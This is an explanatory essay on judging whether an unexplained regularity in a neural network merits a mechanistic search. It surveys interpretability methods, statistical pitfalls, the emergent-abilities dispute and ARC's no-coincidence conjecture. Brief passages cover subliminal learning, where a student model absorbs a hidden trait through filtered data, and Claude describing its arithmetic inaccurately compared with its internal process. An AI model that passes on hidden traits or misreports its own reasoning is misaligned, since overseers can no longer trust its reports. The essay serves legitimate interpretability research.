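# When to keep looking for an explanation of an unexplained regularity in a neural network

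## What an unexplained regularity is, and what would explain it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that no person chose. The program turns an input (a sentence, an image, a pair of integers) into a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using the weights, and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero. It repeats these steps through a series of layers to produce an output. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights by feeding the network examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and shifting the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A language model is a neural network that outputs probabilities for the next word or word fragment, and it can have billions of weights.

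So the builders write only the training procedure. Lillicrap and Kording's *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that practitioners understand those lines well enough to teach them. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt able to say how those weights tell a cat from a dog. Little had changed by 2025, when *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, said that developers need only design the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the same about the company's own language model, Claude.

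Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know a network's weights exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly, and can alter the computation at any point to any precision. Biologists have no comparable access to what they study. But researchers still lack a way to get from billions of exact small facts to a statement that would let somebody predict what the network will do next.

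A regularity is a pattern in a network's behaviour that recurs over a specified set of inputs at a measurable rate. For example, Claude adds two-digit numbers correctly without writing out the steps. A candidate explanation is a proposed account of why the pattern occurs, and it must predict results nobody has seen yet. A regularity is unexplained until a candidate explanation for it has passed testing.

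### How researchers look inside

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for these accounts in the network's internals. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) count four uses of the term. The loosest covers all research on interpreting AI models. The narrow use, which matters here, requires a claim about the causes between input and output.

An activation is a number or list of numbers that the network computes on the way from input to output. If someone asks Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, each layer produces a list of activations for each word of the question. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in those numbers, such as a connection with Texas. (Some authors use "feature" for the pattern of numbers instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the two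 meanings using philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation and its content.) Neurons, the individual units of the network, tend to respond to several unrelated features. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites activations as sums of a few recurring directions, and interpret those directions as features.

A circuit is a subset of the network's parts that researchers think carries out a given behaviour. For example, one small circuit continues repetitions. Given "ABABA", some components locate an earlier "A", others attend to whatever followed it, and the model predicts "B". Researchers call these components induction heads. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property off the activations, such as whether a sentence is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but determining whether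 the network uses it requires an intervention.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes or neutralises a part to see what changes. As Claude completed a rhyming couplet, its internal state already represented "rabbit" as the last word of the second line. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted that part of the state, the line ended in "habit". Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes it as three runs of the network: one on the original input, one on an altered input, and one that combines them. Anthropic did something close to this when it swapped the Texas features for California ones in the Dallas question, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the intermediate step matters, but it is not yet an explanation. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026)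 repeats a warning from the methodological literature that patching shows a causal contribution under one set-up and does not reveal the whole algorithm.

### Four meanings of "it has an explanation"

Every regularity in a neural network has an explanation in the uninteresting sense that the weights compute it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation. If a network f outputs y on input x, the full record of the arithmetic that leads from x to y explains the output, and even amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y. Such a record exists for every network and every input, but it helps nobody because it is enormous and covers only one input.

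A stronger claim is that the regularity is explicable, meaning that it has an explanation much shorter than the full list of the network's weights and operations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest, as a rough test, that the length of the explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights and should not depend on the number of inputs. Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the idea with tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but can be played without losing by following three rules. Some networks have such explanations. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol translated a network that plays the video game Breakout into Python code, and the code agreed with the network in every game state. Two other models, which had the weights but could not run the network, both found that it ignores the bricks. This network was easy to explain, though,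 because another AI model had written its weights directly and set only 4% of them, whereas a standard training method sets nearly all.

A person may still not be able to understand the short account. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the document inside it but no clearer. Lillicrap and Kording report that engineers had compressed image-recognition networks to about 100,000 parameters, and that the compressed versions were not "in any meaningful sense human understandable". A network may also rely on concepts that no human could grasp, however good the translation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that important behaviour does not depend on such concepts.

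Finally, the explanation may be a cause in training. Lillicrap and Kording thought this was the best kind of understanding available, because the learning rule and architecture fit on a few pages, unlike the learned weights. But a cause in training explains how the network acquired the behaviour, not how the trained network produces it.

Subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is a case where these meanings differ. In the version in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it produce sequences of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to the trait. Then they train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the teacher's responses and ask it 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" The regularity is the share of answers that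 express a love of cats. Students sometimes acquire the trait from the numbers alone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes one that answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

The record of the arithmetic was available from the first day. The experimenters also knew a cause in training, because they had given the teacher the trait and started the student from the same base model. Neither showed what had changed inside the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises a later explanation, in which adding a single list of numbers (a steering vector) to the teacher's activations has nearly the same effect as instructing it to love cats, and the student learns a vector that points the same way during training. That explanation is short and most people can follow it. Yet someone could add the vector to a model, watch the preference appear, and still have no idea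 why those numbers and not others amount to a liking for cats.

Even the cause in training is less settled than it looked. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The steering-vector experiments also used LoRA to train their students. If the LoRA explanation is right, "the teacher loved cats and the base model was the same" is a true but incomplete account of the cause.

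### Right answers and right steps

When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude describes the method taught in school, carrying the 1. But Anthropic found that inside the model, one path estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. The school method also gives 95, so it predicts Claude's answer correctly even though it wrongly describes how Claude gets there.

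Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the network's activations. A full record of the network's arithmetic would be perfectly faithful in both senses, so faithfulness is useful only if the explanation is also brief.

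A small case makes the distinction exact. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add whole numbers a and b and give the remainder after division by 59, the way a clock turns 10 + 3 into 1. The networks place each number on a circle, with a at the angle wa, where w is a fixed multiple of 2π/59. From there two methods lead to the sum. The Clock method adds the two angles, which requires the network to multiply its inputs together, and gives each possible answer c the score

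cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Pizza method takes the midpoint of the two points instead. The midpoint lies on the line through the centre at half the summed angle, so doubling its angle recovers the sum. But its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b were, and that distance carries through into the score:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both formulas are highest when c is the right answer, but only the Pizza score shrinks towards zero when a and b sit on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The scores for correct answers did not depend on a − b in a network with ordinary attention (the component that lets a language model combine information from different positions), but they did in a second network, whose attention Zhong and colleagues had fixed at a constant value. When they cut this second network down to one circle at a time, the Clock formula accounted for about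 75% of the variance in its scores and the Pizza formula for about 99%. Its accuracy also fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza method predicts.

Anyone who compared only the final answers would have accepted the Clock for both networks, because the Clock formula always gives the correct sum. Explaining 75% of the variance might also have looked like a decent first approximation. But the errors had a specific pattern that a rival account predicted, and this counted against the Clock.

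The Pizza account was also incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues checked the angle-doubling step by running the relevant layer on every possible input and examining the outputs. They knew that the layer doubles the angle but had not shown how. Comparing activations layer by layer does not reveal a gap like this, because a lookup table for the layer would match just as well.

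McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one method. The network picks a modest number of frequencies (values of w), and for each, certain neurons switch on only when the answer belongs to a particular set of candidates. The right answer is the one candidate that all the sets share. They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two versions of a textbook search procedure, one written with a linked list and the other with a queue.

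The two networks take the same steps at the level of the template, but not at the level of individual activations. Williams and colleagues argue that no level of description is uniquely correct and that the choice should depend on what the researcher wants to do. That seems right, but researchers can abuse this freedom. A researcher whose explanation fails at one level can move to a coarser one where it fits, and a researcher who wants to keep going can always demand a finer one. Researchers can guard against this by naming the level and the precision before looking at the results.

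Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic. It must be model-level, meaning that it explains the network itself and not the larger product around it, which may include search tools and prompting tricks. It must be ontic, meaning that the things it mentions exist. Their example of a failure is explaining a pen's fall from a desk by saying that the aether pushed it. It must be causal-mechanistic, tracing a chain from cause to effect without unexplained gaps, which excludes correlations, appeals to purpose and bare general laws. Finally, it must be falsifiable. They don't elaborate on this condition, but the term ordinarily means that some result could show the explanation to be wrong.

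The requirement that an explanation have no gaps is strict. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that induction heads, one of the field's best-known findings, would not meet an end-to-end requirement, because the account does not cover how the model detects that "ABABA" is a repeating pattern or how it gets from attending to the earlier "B" to predicting one. A correct account of a cause in training also fails, because it does not explain how the finished weights produce the behaviour. It is probably best to treat the four conditions as a description of a finished explanation, and to expect most candidates to fall short for a long time.

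When a pattern is stable and the only account anyone has of it is the network's arithmetic, the practical question is whether more searching is justified. The networks that do modular addition are an encouraging precedent. Sharkey and colleagues recall that researchers understood the first one's strategy only in retrospect, so anyone who had given up early would have missed it. But people can make the same argument for any search, including one with nothing to find. The weights explain the behaviour in the sense that they compute it, but this doesn't show that a short explanation exists.

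## Checking that the regularity is real

Most reports of odd behaviour in a language model start with examples. A few striking examples can result from chance, the wording of the questions, or how the answers were scored, and then there is nothing in the network's internals to explain. Checking for these causes takes far less work than studying activations and circuits, so it should come first.

### Stating the pattern as a rate

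Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, distinguish a behaviour pattern from a collection of noteworthy examples. A pattern predicts outputs from inputs, so data can count against it. They start with a null hypothesis that the pattern is absent, for example that a model asked to summarise a famous novel writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time. This hypothesis specifies a set of inputs, what to count, and a rate for comparison. If the researchers can reject it based on the data, they have found a behaviour.

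A word's frequency means little without a comparison. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) reports that "delves" appeared 14.38 times per million words in scientific abstracts in 2024, up from 0.21 in 2020. This increase is in what scientists publish, so to connect it to a model, the researchers also had a language model write abstracts and counted the words in those.

### Sampling error and the number of patterns searched

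Suppose, as an illustration, that a word appears in 30 of 1,000 replies from a new version of a model and in 10 of 1,000 replies from the old one. The rates are 3% and 1%, and the pooled rate is 2%. If the two versions really used the word equally often, the difference between two such samples would have a standard error of

√(2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0063.

The observed difference of 0.02 looks reliable, at about 3.2 standard errors. If there were no true difference, the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction would be about 0.0014.

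But the calculation assumes that the replies are independent. If the 1,000 replies are ten answers to each of 100 prompts, a single prompt about caves could supply a third of the hits. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for this clustering, and found that they can be more than three times as large as those that ignore it. Tripling the standard error would reduce z to about 1.1, and chance produces a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

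The calculation also assumes that the researcher chose the word in advance. If the researcher scanned 100 words and picked the one with the biggest jump, the usual threshold of 0.05 is too lenient, because about five words would pass it by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0005, and the word fails because its p-value is 0.0014. If none of the 100 words had changed and they varied independently, there would still be about a 13% chance that at least one would have a p-value that low.

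*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) compared the exam scores of four models that answered under different personas, such as a man or a woman. Five of the 720 comparisons were significant, and only two remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even a few comparisons can produce false positives. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) calculates that comparing four equally good models in pairs gives up to a 26% chance of at least one false positive. In a simulation, the chance was about 19%.

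Automated searches make the problem much worse. Madras and colleagues tested methods in which one language model looks for patterns in another model's behaviour. The false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported patterns that are not real, ranged from 0.4 to 0.95. They then used half of the queries to find patterns and the other half to test them, with a statistical correction. This lowered the rate to around their target of 0.1, but the methods made an average of 36% fewer true discoveries with the same number of queries. A researcher who drops every pattern that fails such a strict test will therefore drop some real ones.

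It is usually better to treat the word as a hypothesis and test it on a fresh sample. The researcher is then testing only one word, so the 0.05 threshold applies again. If the true rates are 3% and 1%, a test on another 1,000 replies from each version would meet that threshold about nine times in ten. The sample should probably be larger, because when a word is chosen for its big jump, the true difference is likely to be smaller than the first sample showed.

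Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) built this separation into their method in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They show a language model about 20 pairs of responses from an original model and a modified one, and ask it to state how the two models differ. A second language model reads the statement and responses to prompts held back from the first stage, without being told which model wrote each response, and scores how well the statement fits the responses.

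When Pope and colleagues applied this to a model whose stored facts had been edited, about 41 of 135 proposed differences passed on one set of prompts. The differences were small. The scores correctly ordered a pair of responses, one from each model, about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On other topics, they did so only 57% of the time. A pattern can pass a significance test and still be too weak or too narrow to justify a long search.

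### Changing the conditions

Next, the researcher repeats the measurement under different conditions, most obviously with different prompt wording and sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

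A system prompt, the developer's instructions placed before the user's text, can hide a pattern as well as create one. The system prompt for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding tool forbids talk of goblins unless it is clearly relevant (Willison, 2026), so anyone counting mentions of goblins there would have underestimated the habit that OpenAI was investigating.

Checking a regularity across model versions and training seeds takes more care. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Researchers can rarely retrain a large model to see whether the regularity returns. For a small language model, *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten training runs at each of five sizes, and reports that results are largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

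A pattern that vanishes under a new condition may still be real, but the claim about it has to be narrower. If a habit appears in one training run and not in nine others, the claim covers only that one network, and the training data alone can't explain the habit. The claim about subliminal learning may need narrowing in this way, since one account ties the effect to a particular training method.

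### When the scoring makes the pattern

A metric can create a pattern in the scores that is missing from the outputs. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They traced much of the effect of rewording a question to the scoring, although many researchers had believed that rewording greatly changes how well models answer. Rigid answer matching, for example, marks a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it differently from the reference answer.

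Two reasonable metrics can also show different trends. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) compared asking a model to choose an answer with measuring the probability it assigns to each answer written as a statement. The results diverged systematically with model size and with further training after pre-training. Neither metric is simply wrong here, so a researcher has to say which behaviour the claim is about.

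The best-known dispute of this kind concerns emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) used the term for abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of score against model size, the line stays flat and then rises sharply.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the metric often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens (words or word fragments) long and scores a point only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, earns the point with probability p¹⁰.

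| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The model improves steadily from row to row, but its exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test set exaggerates the jump. At p = 0.5, the model gives about one perfect answer in a thousand, so it will usually score zero on a 200-question test and appear unable to do the task.

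Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that tokens are not independent, but they could still check their account's predictions. When they scored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by counting wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by scoring them with a sharp cutoff.

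They also raised the multiple-comparisons problem. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations in which to find a jump (the paper gives roughly a million).

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities came from the analysis, not that language models have none. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises their formula for detecting jumps, which divides the whole range of scores by the typical step between neighbouring models. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give only 8.5, well below the threshold, despite the jump from 20% to 90%. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the 92% figure, which came from a list that Wei had labelled by hand.

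Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that people often care about exact match. Somebody who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is not much use. He also knew of no substantial evidence that smooth metrics on small models could predict large models' exact-match scores. On one task, transliteration into phonetic symbols, even the continuous measure had a sharp bend.

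Prompts often include a few worked examples. *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, by Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, raises the concern that an apparent new ability may therefore reflect the model's general capacity to learn a task from examples.

Later work found jumps that remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pre-training loss, the average error in predicting text. On two multiple-choice exams, models of three sizes did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The turning point remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct choice, a continuous metric.

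Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, showed why one training run per model size can mislead. They made 80 copies of a small language model, reset the final layers of each with a different seed, and trained the copies further on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, the copies fell into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at 25% or more. The groups stayed separate under a continuous metric. In their experiments on simple tasks such as addition, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size, but a graph with one run per size jumped wherever a successful run followed a failed one. So a jump in such a graph can be real even though the size at which it occurs is partly luck.

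Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a change inside the network that coincides with such a jump. They followed ten training runs, with different random seeds, at each of five model sizes. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared at different times in different runs, and never appeared in some small models. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same point, several attention heads began attending to the relevant earlier tokens. Patching these attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump recovered most of the performance. The scoring rule therefore cannot fully explain the jump on this task, although the largest model tested had only 410 million weights.

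Some jumps have become predictable. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues gave small models varying amounts of help, such as part of a worked solution, until the models scored above zero. They fitted a single curve to the effects of size and help, then used it to predict a larger model's score with no help. On a set of school maths problems, a model trained with a thousand times more computation scored 25.9%. Their prediction was within 3 percentage points of this, while the standard method's was 13 points too low. This answers much of Wei's challenge, at least where a worked solution or a stronger model can supply the hints.

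The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are, but giving the same outputs a continuous score can help decide whether to look for a mechanism. If the leap disappears, there is no sudden change inside the network to find, although the gradual improvement may still need explaining. If it remains and recurs across seeds, looking for a mechanism is reasonable.

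### Comparing with the training data

A language model learns by predicting text, so it should roughly reproduce the frequencies in that text. If a word appears in 3% of comparable training documents and 3% of the model's replies, its rate needs no special explanation, though the way the network produces the word might still need one.

Developers often keep their training data private, so researchers compare model output with human writing instead. *Antislop* (2025) compared 67 models with a human baseline and listed the 120 words that each model overused most. "Flickered" was on the list for 66 of the 67 models (98.5%). A pattern shared this widely probably comes from something the models have in common, such as their data or training methods, which an explanation based on one network's peculiarities would miss. But the human baseline may not resemble the models' training data. If that data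 contained a lot of amateur fiction, for instance, part of the excess could come from imitating it.

### When structure is the evidence

Some observations are pictures or patterns of weights, with no obvious rate to test. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn argued that such observations can still be rigorous if they carry a "signal of structure". They mean structure that cannot be an artefact of measurement or come from another source, and so must reflect something in the object itself, even if nobody understands it yet.

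Olah and Jermyn's main example is Robert Hooke's discovery of cells. Neither random noise nor a flaw in the microscope would produce anything so detailed. The observation would be convincing even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and reported only this one, whereas the word in the earlier illustration became much weaker evidence once 99 others had been scanned. Their neural network example is the weights between curve detectors (units in an image network that respond to curved lines), which form a pattern too intricate to be chance.

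They also distrust numbers whose meaning nobody has checked. In one of their own studies of how to extract features from a network, the summary statistics looked promising until they inspected the features and found that the statistics were misleading. The dispute over emergent abilities supports this distrust, since precise accuracy scores gave a false picture of how some models were improving.

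The argument fails when the structure could have come from somewhere else. Olah and Jermyn give the example of saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image influenced a network's decision. Some methods produce maps that look richly structured, but most of that structure comes from the original image. A researcher has to consider every possible source, including the input and the method of measurement. One useful control is to apply the same method to a network with randomised weights.

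The argument also requires an observation with a lot of structure. A rise from 1% to 3% has almost none, and a graph with one score per model has little more, however dramatic its shape. There is no agreed point at which a pattern becomes too complex to be chance, and Olah and Jermyn admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. Even a picture as convincing as Hooke's would show only that the structure exists in the network it came from. How common the structure is across networks is again a question about rates, and answering it requires examining more of them.

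## Reasons to expect an explanation, and reasons to doubt it

Even a regularity that passes every check for chance, wording and scoring may have no short explanation, so anyone deciding whether to look for one needs some idea of how likely it is to exist. The most careful argument for expecting an explanation comes from mathematics, where people often believe a statement long before anyone proves it.

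### The no-coincidence principle

Mathematicians widely believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, though nobody has proved it. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explained this belief by arguing that there is no sign of any reason for one digit to be more common than another, and that a lasting imbalance without a reason would be an outrageous coincidence. If 3 made up 11% of the digits, for example, the first million would contain about 10,000 extra 3s, whereas chance typically produces a deviation of about 300. Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason.

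The reason doesn't have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, although their only proof assumes strong forms of the unproved Riemann hypothesis.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, applies the principle to trained networks. GPT-4 predicts its training text far better than a network with random weights would, and ARC believes that something in GPT-4's internal structure must explain this. Other researchers are divided about the intuition, and the principle is hard to debate because it leaves "outrageous" and "reason" undefined, so ARC proposed a formal version.

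### ARC's conjecture

The conjecture concerns Boolean circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates that turn one string of 0s and 1s into another. (They are unrelated to the circuits that interpretability researchers look for.) A circuit is reversible if every gate sends different inputs to different outputs, so that the circuit as a whole only shuffles the possible strings. For a reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, P(C) is the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

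ARC conjectures that there is an algorithm V, the verifier, which takes C and a string of advice w, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

- For every C with the property P, there is some w, of length polynomial in the size of C, such that V(C, w) = 1, meaning that V accepts.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such w exists.

"Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of the size of the input.

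P plays the part of the outrageous coincidence. The last n input bits have to be zero and the other 2n are free, so there are 2²ⁿ inputs to consider. If C shuffled the strings at random, each of these inputs would have a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that ends in n zeros. The expected number of such hits would be

2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ,

and, treating the inputs as roughly independent, the chance of no hits at all would be

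(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 5, the circuit reads 15 bits. Of the possible inputs, 1,024 end in five zeros, and each of these has a 1 in 32 chance of a hit. The expected number of hits is therefore 32, and the chance of none is about 10⁻¹⁴.

Some circuits have property P for a good reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones, so it never produces a hit, which is unsurprising once you see how the circuit works. ARC hopes that every circuit with P has some structure of this kind, and that a reasonably short piece of advice can point it out.

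Without the 99% condition the conjecture would be trivial, because a verifier that accepted everything would meet the other condition. V may still wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits, and it has to wrongly accept some. For example, a circuit might leave its first n bits alone and scramble the other 2n with no discernible structure. Only 2ⁿ settings of the scrambled bits end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of a hit, so the expected number of hits is now 1 and the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%. If such a circuit has P, the untouched bits are the only structure the advice can describe, so V must accept on that basis. It will then also accept similar circuits that lack P. An explanation in this sense removes most of the surprise without proving the fact. The same idea is behind surprise accounting, a way of measuring what an explanation leaves unexplained.

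If V could never accept a circuit that lacks P, the advice would be a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever "yes" answers to a type of question have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, "no" answers have them too. One hit is a short proof that a circuit lacks P, but showing that it has P means ruling out all 2²ⁿ inputs. Most computer scientists think that NP and coNP differ, so they would not expect short proofs in every case, but ARC asks only for short evidence.

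ARC says that if the conjecture is false it would like to know, because it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable and move to a new research direction. This commitment may go untested for a long time. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. An outright refutation would also be hard. The conjecture is true if NP = coNP, so refuting it would also prove that NP and coNP differ, which is a major open problem in computer science. A refutation that relied on widely accepted assumptions is more realistic.

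ARC's earlier attempts at a formal statement show that a regularity can seem surprising when it isn't. ARC first considered ordinary circuits with a single output bit, and took "always outputs 1" as the coincidence. But some natural ways of generating deep random circuits mostly produce circuits whose output never changes, so a constant output is not surprising. A verifier could also have run the circuit on a few inputs and accepted if every output was 1, without any explanation. In neural networks too, a regularity is only surprising compared with what a network without the proposed mechanism would do.

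### Later work on the conjecture

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, asked which random neural networks behave like random functions. They followed the correlation between a network's responses to two different inputs as it changes from layer to layer. Suppose the two responses start out uncorrelated. After a layer with activation function σ (the simple function that the network applies to each value), and with suitably scaled weights, their correlation is

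(mean of σ)² / (mean of σ²),

where both averages are over values drawn from a standard bell curve. The correlation stays at zero only if σ averages to zero. For tanh, an S-shaped function that is symmetric about zero, it does. For ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, the formula gives 1/π, or about 0.32, after a single layer, and further layers push the correlation towards 1.

A deep, randomly initialized ReLU network tends to respond similarly to different inputs. If a trained ReLU network gives similar outputs across a large set of inputs, that alone is therefore weak evidence of a learned mechanism. The same pattern in a tanh network would need more explaining.

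Dunbar and Aaronson then stated a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and a depth that grows with log n. The coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs of 1s and −1s produces n negative numbers. They are agnostic about whether this version is true. As written, it seems to need repair, because the property isn't rare. Each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing all negative numbers, so the expected number of such inputs is 1, and if the outputs were independent, the chance of having none would again be about 37%. No verifier can accept all of those networks while rejecting 99% of random ones. Requiring only half of the n numbers to be negative would raise the expected number of qualifying inputs to 2^(n/2) and make their absence surprising.

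The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved on to a related claim, the matching sampling principle, which it proposes in *Competing with sampling* (2025). The usual way to estimate a network's average output is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. ARC believes that every network has an explanation of its structure that would let an algorithm do at least as well in the same time by deduction from the weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports an algorithm that beats sampling for wide, simple networks with random weights. ARC compares this result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

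This is progress on estimation, but it is little evidence about whether regularities in trained networks have explanations. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), notes that a randomly initialised network has no structure that an explanation would need to point out. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent account by an ARC researcher, reports that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem involving networks that do have structure, and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag".

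Even complete success would not show that networks have explanations much shorter than their weights. The advice in the no-coincidence conjecture may be longer than the circuit it describes, and the explanations in the matching sampling principle may be as large as the network. ARC has good reasons for allowing this, since it wants explanations for computers to use. But the conjecture gives a researcher little reason to expect a one-page account of why a model overuses a word.

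An explanation can also exist without anyone being able to find it. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If somebody did this to a network, studying its weights would be hopeless. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to watch training and record structure as it forms, but this doesn't help outside researchers who receive only the finished weights. ARC had already named finding sufficiently specific explanations as its main technical risk in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, and had no simple argument for why it should be feasible.

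### Regularities that have no further explanation

Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, lists doubts that he developed while working at ARC. One concerns the Hadamard conjecture, which is that for every multiple of four there is a square grid of 1s and −1s with that many rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to the view that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. Matolcsi calls this an awkward belief to build an alignment agenda on. An informal note, *refuting NCP*, takes the view that the principle probably holds for many compressible systems but not in general.

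Matolcsi worries more about facts that a network has absorbed from its data. For example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama". The full explanation involves the 2008 election and the history behind it, none of which is in the network, so inside GPT-2 the association is a brute fact. But if researchers can call this a brute fact, they can say the same of "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", a regularity that they shouldn't leave unexplained. Matolcsi could not see how to distinguish the two cases, and he gave ARC's full plan about a 0% chance of success, compared with the 10–20% that he says its staff usually gave.

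In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's post, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that the organisation now draws a clearer line between facts about the data, which may be brute, and everything that follows from them by computation, which needs an explanation. ARC prefers brute facts to be simple. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny share of the weights. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model, so it does not qualify. This seems a sensible rule for deciding when the training data is enough of an explanation, although the commenter says that ARC has not tested it yet.

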